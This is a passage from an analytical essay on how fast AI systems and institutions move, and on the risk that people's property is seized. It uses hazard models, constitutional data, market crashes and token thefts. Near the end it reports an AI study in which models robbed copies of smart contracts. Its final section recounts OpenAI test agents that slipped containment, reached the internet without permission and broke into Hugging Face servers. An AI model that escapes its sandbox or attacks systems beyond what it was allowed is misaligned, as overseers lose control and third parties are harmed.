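A rule that delays share transfers by several days might protect the schoolteacher well against one attempted robbery in a lifetime, but badly against one every month. Caplan assumed that danger comes with each generation of ems, so a single calendar year can hold dozens of generations' worth. Someone who thinks that construction and permits set the pace of history would expect danger to arrive about as slowly as it does now. Even if they agreed exactly on the risk per generation, their estimates of the risk per year could differ almost a thousandfold.

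### One risk on three clocks

In this example, minds run at 1,000 times human speed and the economy doubles every month. If Caplan's 0.5 per cent is a constant and independent risk in each 25-year generation, the chance of expropriation within one human year depends only on *n*, the number of generations' worth of danger in that year.

If the danger grows with the amount of thinking done, the year counts as 40 generations, as before. If it grows with economic change, the count depends on how often the economy doubles. At today's doubling time of about 15 years, the economy doubles one and two-thirds times in a 25-year generation, so a year with twelve doublings counts as 7.2 generations. If the danger grows with calendar time, the year counts as one twenty-fifth of a generation.

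| Clock | Generations in one human year | Chance of expropriation in that year | Human years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 40 | 18% | 3.5 |
| Economic change | 7.2 | 3.5% | 19 |
| Human time | 0.04 | 0.02% | about 3,500 |

The rows differ only in the clock they use, yet the top row's risk is about 900 times the bottom row's. The middle row also depends on the disputed forecast that the economy will double every month. If the economy doubled once a year, which is closer to Binder's estimate, that row's risk would be 0.3 per cent.

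Expropriation has several causes, and some may follow machine time while others follow human time. Because the risks from separate causes add up, the fastest-moving causes tend to account for most of the total. If nine-tenths of the danger follows human time and one-tenth follows machine time, the yearly risk is 2 per cent, a hundred times what it would be if all the danger followed human time.

Within a single cause, by contrast, the slowest step limits how often expropriation can happen. Suppose revolutions come every 100 years on average, because grievances and plans take 50 years to form and the physical conditions take another 50. Minds running at 1,000x would get through the grievances and plans in 18 days, but revolutions would still come only about every 50 years. So the danger grows with machine time only if some cause of expropriation can run from start to finish without waiting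 for anything slow.

### Which causes could run at machine speed

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) used records from 185 countries to look for the events that end national constitutions. A constitution can end without anyone losing property, but coups and wars threaten both. In the year of a coup and the two years after it, a constitution was about 2.2 times as likely to end as otherwise. Defeat in war made it about 1.5 times as likely to end.

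Coups seem the danger most likely to grow with machine time, since they need few people and control of only a few offices. If those offices run on software, a coup might involve almost no physical work. But the motive for a coup may still arise on human time. In 1937, Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, was barred from re-election the next year, so he declared the constitution void and issued another. At 1,000x, a four-year term counted in machine time would end after a day and a half, and some president would reach the limit about 250 times a year. If the law counted terms in calendar years, presidents would face that temptation no more often than they do now.

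New ideologies also consist mostly of thinking and persuasion. Elkins and his co-authors write that Colombia's constitutional reform of 1990–91 reportedly inspired Hugo Chávez, whose new Venezuelan constitution followed in 1999. At 1,000x, eight years of machine time pass in about three days. But people often change their politics in response to physical events. Marx wrote about factories that had taken decades to build, and fast minds could not have reacted to them before they existed.

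Wars need weapons, fuel and territory, so the pace of most wars would probably follow that of economic growth, although a war fought entirely by breaking into computers could be much quicker. Technical changes also differ in how much they depend on physical work. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, and those articles would have meant nothing a century earlier. Fast minds could design a technology as important as the railway in an afternoon, but somebody would have to build it before it shifted power or wealth, whereas a new way to forge a digital register would require no construction.

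The largest shift in power might come at the start, whether we measure in machine time or human time. Hanson explained that he wrote so little about humans because "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan called this bizarre in his Econlib rejoinder, because on Hanson's own account humans would become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. Such a sudden change could provoke a seizure of human property in the first month, and the threat might then fade as everyone got used to the new situation.

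We can't tell from history whether the danger grows with machine time, because people have always thought at about the same speed. History does offer a weak test of whether it grows with the pace of economic change, since the world economy grew faster after 1945 than in the nineteenth century. Constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards. Even after allowing for coups, wars and other differences, Elkins and colleagues estimate that the risk of a constitution ending was about 1.7 times as high for those adopted since 1945 as for those adopted before 1919. This fits the idea that faster growth brings more upheaval, but it could also be due to the many new states that appeared after the Second World War. Some of the most durable constitutions have also been in rich countries, despite how much those countries have changed.

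### Risk that changes with age

A constant hazard rate simplifies the arithmetic, but institutions may become safer or more dangerous as they age. People get used to old rules and learn to defend them, but the rules also become less suited to the society they govern. Elkins and his co-authors expected both effects and did not predict which would be stronger. They found that about 7 per cent of constitutions ended before they were two years old. The risk then peaked at around ten years and again at around 35, and constitutions did not begin to stabilise until they were almost 50. Overall, a hazard rate that falls with age fitted the data best.

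I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a later book by the same three researchers, which gives a simpler curve. The risk peaks at age 15, at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year, and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. The researchers compare this with Norwegian marriages, for which the risk of divorce peaks after six years. The curve probably smooths away the earliest deaths. If 7 per cent of constitutions die within two years, the early rate is about 36 per 1,000 a year, which is above the reported peak. So these figures are better evidence that the risk changes with age than of when it peaks.

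A Weibull model with a 0.5 per cent risk in the first generation shows how much this matters. In this model, the cumulative hazard, roughly the total risk so far, grows in proportion to *nᵏ*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls with age if *k* is below 1, and rises with age if *k* is above 1.

| How the hazard changes | Machine time | Economic change | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with age (*k* = 0.5) | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
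| Constant (*k* = 1) | 18% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| Rises with age (*k* = 1.5) | 72% | 9.2% | 0.004% |

If the hazard falls as institutions age, the gap between the machine and human clocks shrinks from about 900-fold to about 30-fold. A year on the machine clock becomes safer because most of the 40 generations live under mature institutions, while a year on the human clock becomes more dangerous because the institution is new for all of it.

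The danger also depends on whether institutions mature in machine time or human time. If they mature in machine time, a constitution adopted by minds running at 1,000 times human speed would be 50 years old after 18 calendar days. Most of the danger would then come in the first few weeks, before the teacher had learned what the new constitution said about pensions. But if trust between humans and fast minds takes human time to build, the constitution would remain immature throughout an em era that lasts only a year or two. The teacher would be worst off if attempts at expropriation came in machine time while trust grew in human time.

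Copying is another reason to doubt the constant-risk formula, because employers could reuse the same stored brain scans whenever they needed new workers. A new copy of an honest accountant would probably be honest too. If copying made 40 generations equivalent to only ten independent trials, the yearly risk on the machine clock would fall from 18 per cent to 4.9 per cent. But copying could also make a failure more complete, since a thief who persuaded one copy of a registrar could probably persuade thousands.

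### What past expropriations suggest about the rate

Records of owners who lost everything allow a rough check on Caplan's 0.5 per cent. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) follows 23 national stock markets from 1900 to 2023. For 21 of them, it gives a continuous record of investors' returns, even across wartime closures. Communist governments closed the other two markets and took the assets, and the yearbook counts shareholders' losses as total in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949. Both markets reopened in the early 1990s.

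Leaving out the years when those two markets were closed, the record covers about 2,700 market-years. Two total losses in that time come to 0.07 per cent a year, or about 1.8 per cent per 25-year generation, more than three times Caplan's figure. In Hanson's world, a rate of 1.8 per cent would give these yearly risks:

| Rate per generation | Machine time | Economic change | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
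| 0.5% (Caplan's assumption) | 18% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| 1.8% (total stock market losses) | 52% | 12% | 0.07% |

Two events are very few to base a rate on. Even if the markets were independent, the record would be compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 6 per cent per generation, so it does not refute Caplan's figure. The events were also not clearly independent, since Russia's revolution helped to inspire China's.

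The rate also depends on what counts as a total loss. Dimson and colleagues acknowledge that one could see the Russian and Chinese seizures as redistribution, and that some shareholders may have recovered part of their money from assets abroad. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) describes an index by William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion that assumes markets lost only half their value when they failed. An article in the trade publication Investment Officer lists a second total loss in Russia in 2022, when shares there became worthless to many foreign investors after the invasion of Ukraine. Counting it would raise the rate to 2.7 per cent. The article also lists German bonds, which hyperinflation made worthless in 1922–23 although nobody seized them.

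The rate also depends on which countries are included. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets* notes that investors in Eastern Europe also received no compensation when communists took over. Adding five such markets, each running from 1900 until a seizure in 1948, would raise the rate to nearly 6 per cent, although adding only markets known to have failed would bias it upward. Judging from American experience would be just as misleading. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, compared 39 markets and found that American shares had the highest real return, at 4.3 per cent a year against a median of 0.8 per cent elsewhere.

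A larger difficulty is that Caplan's figure concerns the expropriation of all humanity. Russia made up about 6 per cent of the world's stock market value in 1900, and China about a third of 1 per cent, so an investor who had spread her money across the world market would have lost only a small part of it in the two countries' revolutions. Spreading her money would not help if fast minds everywhere turned on humans at once. Nothing like that has happened since 1900, but five generations are too few to show that it is rare. Even if the chance were 45 per cent per generation, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of five generations passing without it.

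### Constitutions die more often than property

National constitutions provide many more cases. Elkins and colleagues found 792 new constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82. The researchers count a change as an amendment if it follows the existing constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if it does not. By this definition, half of constitutions last no more than 18 years, and only 19 per cent reach 50. The Local reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted a century, although many of the others were adopted less than a century ago.

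At a constant rate, losing half of constitutions in 18 years means losing 62 per cent in 25 years, more than 100 times Caplan's figure of 0.5 per cent. If that rate scaled with machine time, half would be gone within a week at 1,000x. But most constitutions end without people losing their property. France and Japan both replaced their constitutions after the Second World War, yet both are among the 21 countries with continuous stock market histories. Caplan's figure would follow if about one in 190 constitutional endings led to expropriation.

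An owner could also lose her protection while the constitution survived. The researchers estimate that 70 per cent of constitutions that are unusually easy to amend reach age 50, against 13 per cent of those that are unusually hard to amend. But a fast majority could use that flexibility to delete the clause that protected the teacher's pension. Most amendments are modest, however. Across 92 features of the texts, constitutions before and after a year of amendments had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor.

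### Owners who no longer work or fight

Neither record covers a population of owners whom nobody needed. Elkins and his co-authors argue that a constitution restrains a ruler only if enough people expect one another to resist when he breaks it. The text helps them agree on what counts as a breach. If software had replaced the workers, soldiers and officials who could once refuse orders, the teacher and her friends could agree that somebody had broken the constitution but have no way to stop him. The historical rates would then understate her risk.

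They could also be too high. Revolutionaries in Russia and China saw landlords and capitalists as a ruling class and took their property partly to break their power. Fast minds would have less reason to fear retired humans who commanded no workers or armies. Neither the stock market data nor the constitutional data separates working owners from idle ones, so the data can't show which of these effects would be larger.

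The owners in these records also faced opponents who thought no faster than they did, and some had a warning. According to NBER, markets that later disappeared fell by 27 per cent in the year before they closed. The warning was not very clear, because markets that closed and later recovered had fallen by 16 per cent. Still, a Shanghai shareholder who became worried in 1948 had months to sell what he could and take a ship to Hong Kong. If events ran on machine time, 1,000 times faster, a year's warning would last less than nine hours.

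## How fast AI systems and human institutions are today

Most of the examples so far use a speed-up of 1,000x, which comes from Hanson's reasoning about careers in a fast-growing economy. Nobody has measured a mind that fast. But AI companies publish how quickly their systems produce text, and official rules set deadlines for much of what courts and exchanges do. These figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between AI systems and institutions today.

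### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. They calculate the rate from how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

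An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

People seem to process information slowly even when the speed of their fingers doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. One record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds before making any moves. The arrangement takes 65 bits to describe, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions memorise about 5 bits per second from pages of binary digits and 18 from a shuffled pack of cards.

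The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50, and it gives 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech across 17 languages, presumably because the two estimates allow for different amounts of predictability. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, treat such estimates as accurate to about an order of magnitude. Many of the rates also come from champions. Zimmer (2024) reports in the New York Times that the average typist in a study of 168,000 volunteers managed 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same method.

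A more basic dispute is about what to count. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. But he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and the schoolteacher relies on conscious tasks when she reads a notice about her shares, understands it and decides what to do. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises the possibility that people may have a stream of plans and ideas that runs faster than anything they express, though its speed is still unknown. If so, comparisons of output make people look slower than they are.

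### How fast AI systems produce text

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then called its most intelligent model, can produce up to 750 tokens per second. That is up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of around 54 tokens per second. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) says the fast version is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5. Er works for Cerebras, which makes the chips that run the fast version.

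Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis confirmed the speed, which was 23 times that of the median provider and implies a median of about 43 tokens per second. Ordinary services seem to run at roughly 40 to 70 tokens, or 30 to 50 words, per second.

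Smaller models can go faster. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a coding model that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second. Nine days later, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who put the model's speed at over 1,200. Willison also describes a chip from the start-up Taalas that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, at 17,000 tokens per second.

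The table compares these rates with speech at 160 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable pace for presentations, and with reading at 238 words a minute, which Xie and Alanwar give for non-fiction.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second | Compared with speech | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (August 2026) | about 54 | 40 | 15x | 10x |
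| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (August 2026) | up to 750 | 560 | 210x | 140x |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras (May 2026) | 981 | 740 | 280x | 190x |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (February 2026) | over 1,200 | 900 | 340x | 230x |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas (February 2026) | 17,000 | 12,750 | 4,800x | 3,200x |

A speed of 1,200 tokens per second is about 4,500 bits per second by the method used for the typist. Zheng and Meister expected machines to reach similar speeds. They wrote that roads suit creatures that process 10 bits per second, and that once the last human driver retires, people could rebuild the roads for machines that process kilobits per second. Humans would then have to keep off them, they wrote, as snails should keep off motorways. Clark cites this passage in *Import AI 384* and calls the difference between human and machine thinking speeds the best argument for AI risk. The difference is more worrying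 for property than for roads, because the teacher could avoid the roads by staying at home, but her pension would still be tied to the economy.

Top speeds have not risen steadily. In October 2024, Willison saw Cerebras run a 70-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per second, faster than any of the larger models in the table. Since then, much larger and more capable models have become available at about 1,000 tokens per second.

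Speed can also be expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the usual price. Hanson assumed that the cost of a mind would rise in proportion to its speed, but here the price of one faster copy would have bought six ordinary ones. Prices may not reflect costs, however, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI charged only twice as much for four times the speed when it introduced a faster version of Kimi K2 in 2025.

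### Why output speed is not thinking speed

A model's output rate can be a misleading measure of how fast it thinks. The fastest models in the table are also the weakest. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and when Willison asked both for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, the smaller one finished much sooner but drew what looked like an orange duck merged with the bicycle. The Taalas chip stores its model's parameters at very low precision, which usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

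Many models also write long chains of reasoning that the user never sees. These tokens count towards the output rate, but many of them are false starts and checks. People do much of the equivalent work without putting it into words, so a thousand tokens of hidden reasoning may correspond to a few seconds of human thought or to several minutes. Any single estimate of how much faster an AI system is than a person is therefore doubtful, even for one kind of task.

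A model working on a real task also has to read its instructions, run programs and wait for the results. OpenAI estimates how long Codex-Spark takes over a task by adding the time to read the input, the time to generate the output, the time tools take to run, and network delays. A faster chip shortens the first two, but it doesn't speed up a test that takes ten minutes to run.

### How fast they finish whole tasks

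Time to a finished answer is a better guide to speed than tokens per second. Hong, a reporter for DigitalToday, writes that for a request to Kimi K2.6 with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the Cerebras service took 5.6 seconds and Moonshot AI's own service took 163.7. At 981 tokens per second, Cerebras needs only half a second to produce 500 tokens. More than nine-tenths of the 5.6 seconds was therefore spent on other steps, presumably reading the input, hidden reasoning and network delays.

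A person who read the input at 238 words a minute and typed the answer at 51 would need about 39 minutes, even without pausing to think. So the fast service was roughly 400 times as quick as a person, and the ordinary one roughly 14 times. This comparison includes all the delays, but it covers only one type of request, and a lawyer who knew where to look might skip most of the 7,500 words.

Faster chips speed up longer work by less. Er reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast as the standard version, but completed GDP-Val, a set of professional knowledge-work tasks, only 5.6 times as fast. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that steps other than token generation took about 12 per cent of the original time. Even instant generation would then have made the whole job less than nine times as fast. Cerebras ran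 these tests on its own product and had an incentive to report a large gain, so the reported gain is more likely to be too high than too low.

Faster runs are also less useful if they fail more often. GitLab, which sells software for managing code, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra finished a typical run 43.4 per cent faster than GPT-5.6 Sol but solved 63.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 76.7 per cent for Sol. If "43.4 per cent faster" means that Astra took 43.4 per cent less time, it saved about 31 per cent of the time per solved task, before counting the time people spend finding and repairing failures. Astra also used 42.7 per cent fewer tokens, so nearly all of the time saved came from generating fewer tokens rather than generating each one faster.

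Speed gains can add up even if chips stay the same. Tamindir's *GPT-6.1 Terra Geldi, Sol'un Yarı Fiyatına 3 Kat Hızlı Çalışıyor* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026, finishes tasks on average more than three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI based this claim on its own tests.

In July 2026, the software engineer Jarred Sumner described how AI, under one engineer, had ported 535,496 lines of code (rewritten them for a different language or system) in 11 days. If we guess that a programmer could port 500 lines every working day, the same job would take one person more than four years, so the project went about 140 times as fast. If we guess 100 lines a day, it went about 700 times as fast.

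Many copies of a model can share such a project, so neither figure is the speed-up of a single mind. Writing out the code was probably a small part of the work. If a line averages ten tokens, a single model at 1,200 tokens per second could output the whole port in about 75 minutes. Porting also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and tests can reveal many of the mistakes. Someone planning to take the teacher's shares would have no old program to copy and could not test the theft by repeating it many times.

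### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. A rising time horizon is not evidence that AI systems are getting faster or that they can work alone for that long, though people sometimes read it that way.

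A model with a time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. Its time horizon would be the same whether it finished each task in ten minutes or two days. Running it on a chip that generates tokens ten times as fast would not change its time horizon either, unless the tests had a time limit. To estimate a speed-up, researchers would have to divide the human's time by the AI's time on the same tasks and decide how to count the tasks the AI failed.

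The time horizon still matters to the teacher because it suggests how long a plan an AI system can carry through. A system with a ten-hour horizon running at 400x could finish a ten-hour plan in 90 seconds, but it could not necessarily carry out a plan requiring two years of thought in less than two days. Speed helps with long plans only if the system can notice and correct its mistakes along the way.

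### How fast institutions respond

Official rules and records give some firm figures for how fast institutions act, although many are legal deadlines, not averages. The quickest responses are automatic. Under a plan the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2012, trading in a share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

Freezing a bank account through a court takes longer. EU Regulation 655/2014 lets a creditor freeze a debtor's account in another member state without warning the debtor. If the creditor does not yet have a judgment, the court has ten working days to decide after receiving a complete application. The bank must then carry out any freezing order without delay.

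The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally require 14 days' notice before a hearing on a motion, such as a request for an injunction. A judge can shorten the notice, and in an emergency can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period.

Central banks can act within a day once they decide to meet. The Bank of England's records show that its Monetary Policy Committee held a special meeting on 19 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and announced a cut in interest rates to 0.1 per cent the same day.

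Statutes vary most in how long they take. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after the European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and many of its duties applied only later. But Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within six days of its introduction, so a legislature can move quickly when nearly everyone agrees that there is an emergency.

The last two columns show how much machine time each response would take at the two speeds from the Kimi example.

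| Response | Human time | Machine time at 14x | Machine time at 400x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause trading in a share (US) | 15 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Hold an emergency interest-rate meeting (UK) | 1 day | 2 weeks | 13 months |
| Pass an emergency statute (UK) | 6 days | 12 weeks | 6.6 years |
| Freeze an account by court order (EU) | 10 working days | 6 months | 15 years |
| Hear a request for an injunction after normal notice (US) | 14 days | 6 months | 15 years |
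| Pass the AI Act (EU) | 3.3 years | 46 years | 1,300 years |

The slowest response in the table takes about seven million times as long as the quickest, while the two AI speeds differ by a factor of less than 30. The safety of the teacher's shares therefore depends far more on which institution has to act than on whether the thief pays for the faster AI service.

At 400x, a seizure that would take two years of planning at human speed and ten days of physical work would take less than 12 days, just within the 14 days' notice for an injunction hearing. At 14x, it would take about two months, so the court could act first. Both results assume that the AI system can manage two years' worth of planning without a serious mistake, and the speed figures don't show whether it can.

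Most of the times in the table are also measured from a late starting point. The ten working days begin when the court has a complete application, so they exclude the weeks in which the teacher might not know that anything was wrong, and the time she needs to find a lawyer and gather evidence. They also exclude the time it takes to find and return the money after the order. However, the teacher's bank can buy the same fast models as the thief. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists security response and financial research among the uses of its fastest service.

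## Cases in which machines acted before people could respond

Official response times leave out the period before anyone notices a problem. Several times since 2010, software has done most of its damage before people could intervene: on stock markets, in digital token systems and, in 2026, at AI companies. These cases give a rough idea of which part of the response is slow and when people can remedy the losses afterwards.

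### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a trader at an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold them personally or through a broker, but chose a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When frightened traders began trading more, the program sold faster. It sold all the contracts within 20 minutes.

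Shares followed the futures down. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave Congress a first account in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The Dow Jones index was already down 3.9 per cent when it lost about another 5.5 per cent in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. It then regained nearly all of that 5.5 per cent in a minute and a half. One stock opened above $40, sold for a penny, and closed above $40. It sold for a penny because automated selling had used up every better bid, leaving only placeholder bids that some dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

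Even an owner who was not watching the market could lose money in those minutes. Suppose the schoolteacher had left a stop-loss order, a common precaution, to sell a $40 share if it fell to $35. She would ordinarily have got about $35, but on 6 May the highest bid might have been $17. By the time she heard about the sale, the share would have been worth $40 again, and she would no longer have owned it.

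The crash did not require any program to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) studied E-mini trading records for that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-speed traders did not change their usual pattern of trading as prices collapsed.

The fall in the futures ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. People made their first important decision only after the markets had closed, when officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before that period. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, puts the number of such trades at more than 20,000, in over 300 securities.

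The teacher would have got her share back if it had sold for $15, but at $17 the sale would have stood and left her $23 poorer. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out that trades that caused substantial losses could have escaped cancellation. About two billion shares changed hands in those 20 minutes, more than 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their earlier prices. Up to 40 million shares traded further away, and the exchanges cancelled only the most extreme of those trades.

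Officials decided within a few hours which trades to cancel, but regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. The exchanges could cancel trades without knowing who had caused the crash because they had a record of every trade's time and price. The court hearing the teacher's case would be in a much better position if it had an equally good record of who owned her shares before the theft.

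### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stockbroking firm Knight Capital had a warning before its accident, but nobody acted on it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in late July 2012 a technician updating the eight computers that sent the firm's orders to market missed one of them. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error. The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

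When trading began, the eighth computer did not keep track of which customer orders it had already filled, so it kept sending new orders for them. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their main monitoring tool had no automatic alarm, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy.

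Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new program from the seven computers that were working properly, and this spread the fault to those seven as well. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Within a year it had merged with another trading firm.

Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, Knight's staff could have disconnected the machine at any time. They noticed almost at once that something was wrong, and spent the rest of the 45 minutes working out what it was. The e-mails had given them 89 minutes to act beforehand, about twice as long as the accident lasted.

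Exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. In other stocks, Knight's partners had traded at prices that looked fairly normal, and they kept their gains. Knight could not claim theft, since its own software had placed the orders. Anyone who lets fast software trade for them runs a similar risk, because the law may treat the software's mistakes as their own decisions.

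### Price jumps that no one can react to

Some market events end before a person could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 sudden jumps and falls that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total.

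Johnson and colleagues compare the durations of these events with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice something and act. Events shorter than this were much more common than longer ones, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. The researchers interpret the change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

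The price data do not identify who was trading, so this interpretation is indirect. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, argue that a human trader could set off such an event as well as a machine could. In 100 heavily traded American shares, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although a third of the 2021 events fell on one day, during a buying frenzy that January. The events tended to happen when few people or programs were offering to trade, so even a modest order could move the price a long way.

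The size of the effect matters more to the teacher than its cause. Many prices did not fully recover within the next hundred trades, but a 1 per cent change in one share hardly affects somebody who plans to keep it for twenty years. Although the events were far too fast for people to respond to, she could have kept her shares through all 18,520 of them without losing anything, unless a stop-loss order had sold her shares at the wrong moment.

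### Two thefts of digital tokens

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a ledger of digital tokens that thousands of computers maintain together. Its investors had put in about 14 per cent of all ether, Ethereum's currency. On 17 June 2016, somebody used a flaw in the program to take around 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million.

People noticed the theft within hours, but no official had the power to freeze the money. The fund's rules happened to prevent the thief from spending it for several weeks, and Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about whether to undo the theft. On 20 July, most of the network switched to a version of the ledger in which the investors could withdraw their ether. A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger, on which the thief still owned the tokens, going under the name Ethereum Classic.

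Beanstalk, another project on Ethereum, let people who deposited tokens vote on how to run it. On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in tokens for a few seconds, which gave him more than two-thirds of the votes. He used them to pass a proposal that sent him the project's funds, and then repaid the loan. The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept less than half of that.

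The program accepted the vote as valid, so this was closer to a change in the law than to a break-in. The rules required a day's wait between the proposal and the emergency vote. The proposal was public throughout, but nobody who understood it raised the alarm in time. A waiting period does little for the teacher unless someone on her side reads the notices.

Ethereum's users did not reverse the Beanstalk theft, or the theft of about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, an exchange for digital tokens, in February 2025. They probably treated The DAO differently partly because so many of the people who kept the ledger had money in The DAO or feared what a thief with so much ether might do. This fits Assadi's argument that holders defend each other's property when they feel threatened themselves. It also suggests that the threat has to be large, since sharing a ledger with everyone else on Ethereum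 was not enough to get Beanstalk's depositors their money back.

People devised all these thefts. Anthropic tested whether AI systems could do the same, using copies of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move tokens, and published the results in December 2025. In simulation, the systems found ways to rob 207 of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Descriptions of some of those thefts were probably in the systems' training data, which would have made the task easier.

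A second test avoided this problem by using 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. The systems found two from which a thief could have taken a total of $3,694. One of the systems, GPT-5, used $3,476 of computing in the search, so a thief would barely have made a profit. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what they could do now. However, a contract's owner can run the same search before putting money into the contract.

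### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolated computers to keep the agents off the internet. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what went wrong.

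The first signs came weeks before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the tests, and the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The next day, OpenAI took that service offline, withdrew the agents' access and closed the gaps it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

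Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they gained administrator control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Other attempts failed, according to OpenAI's report. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, thought the attacker was somewhat cautiously working out what it could do and was not trying to break things (Fortune, 2026).

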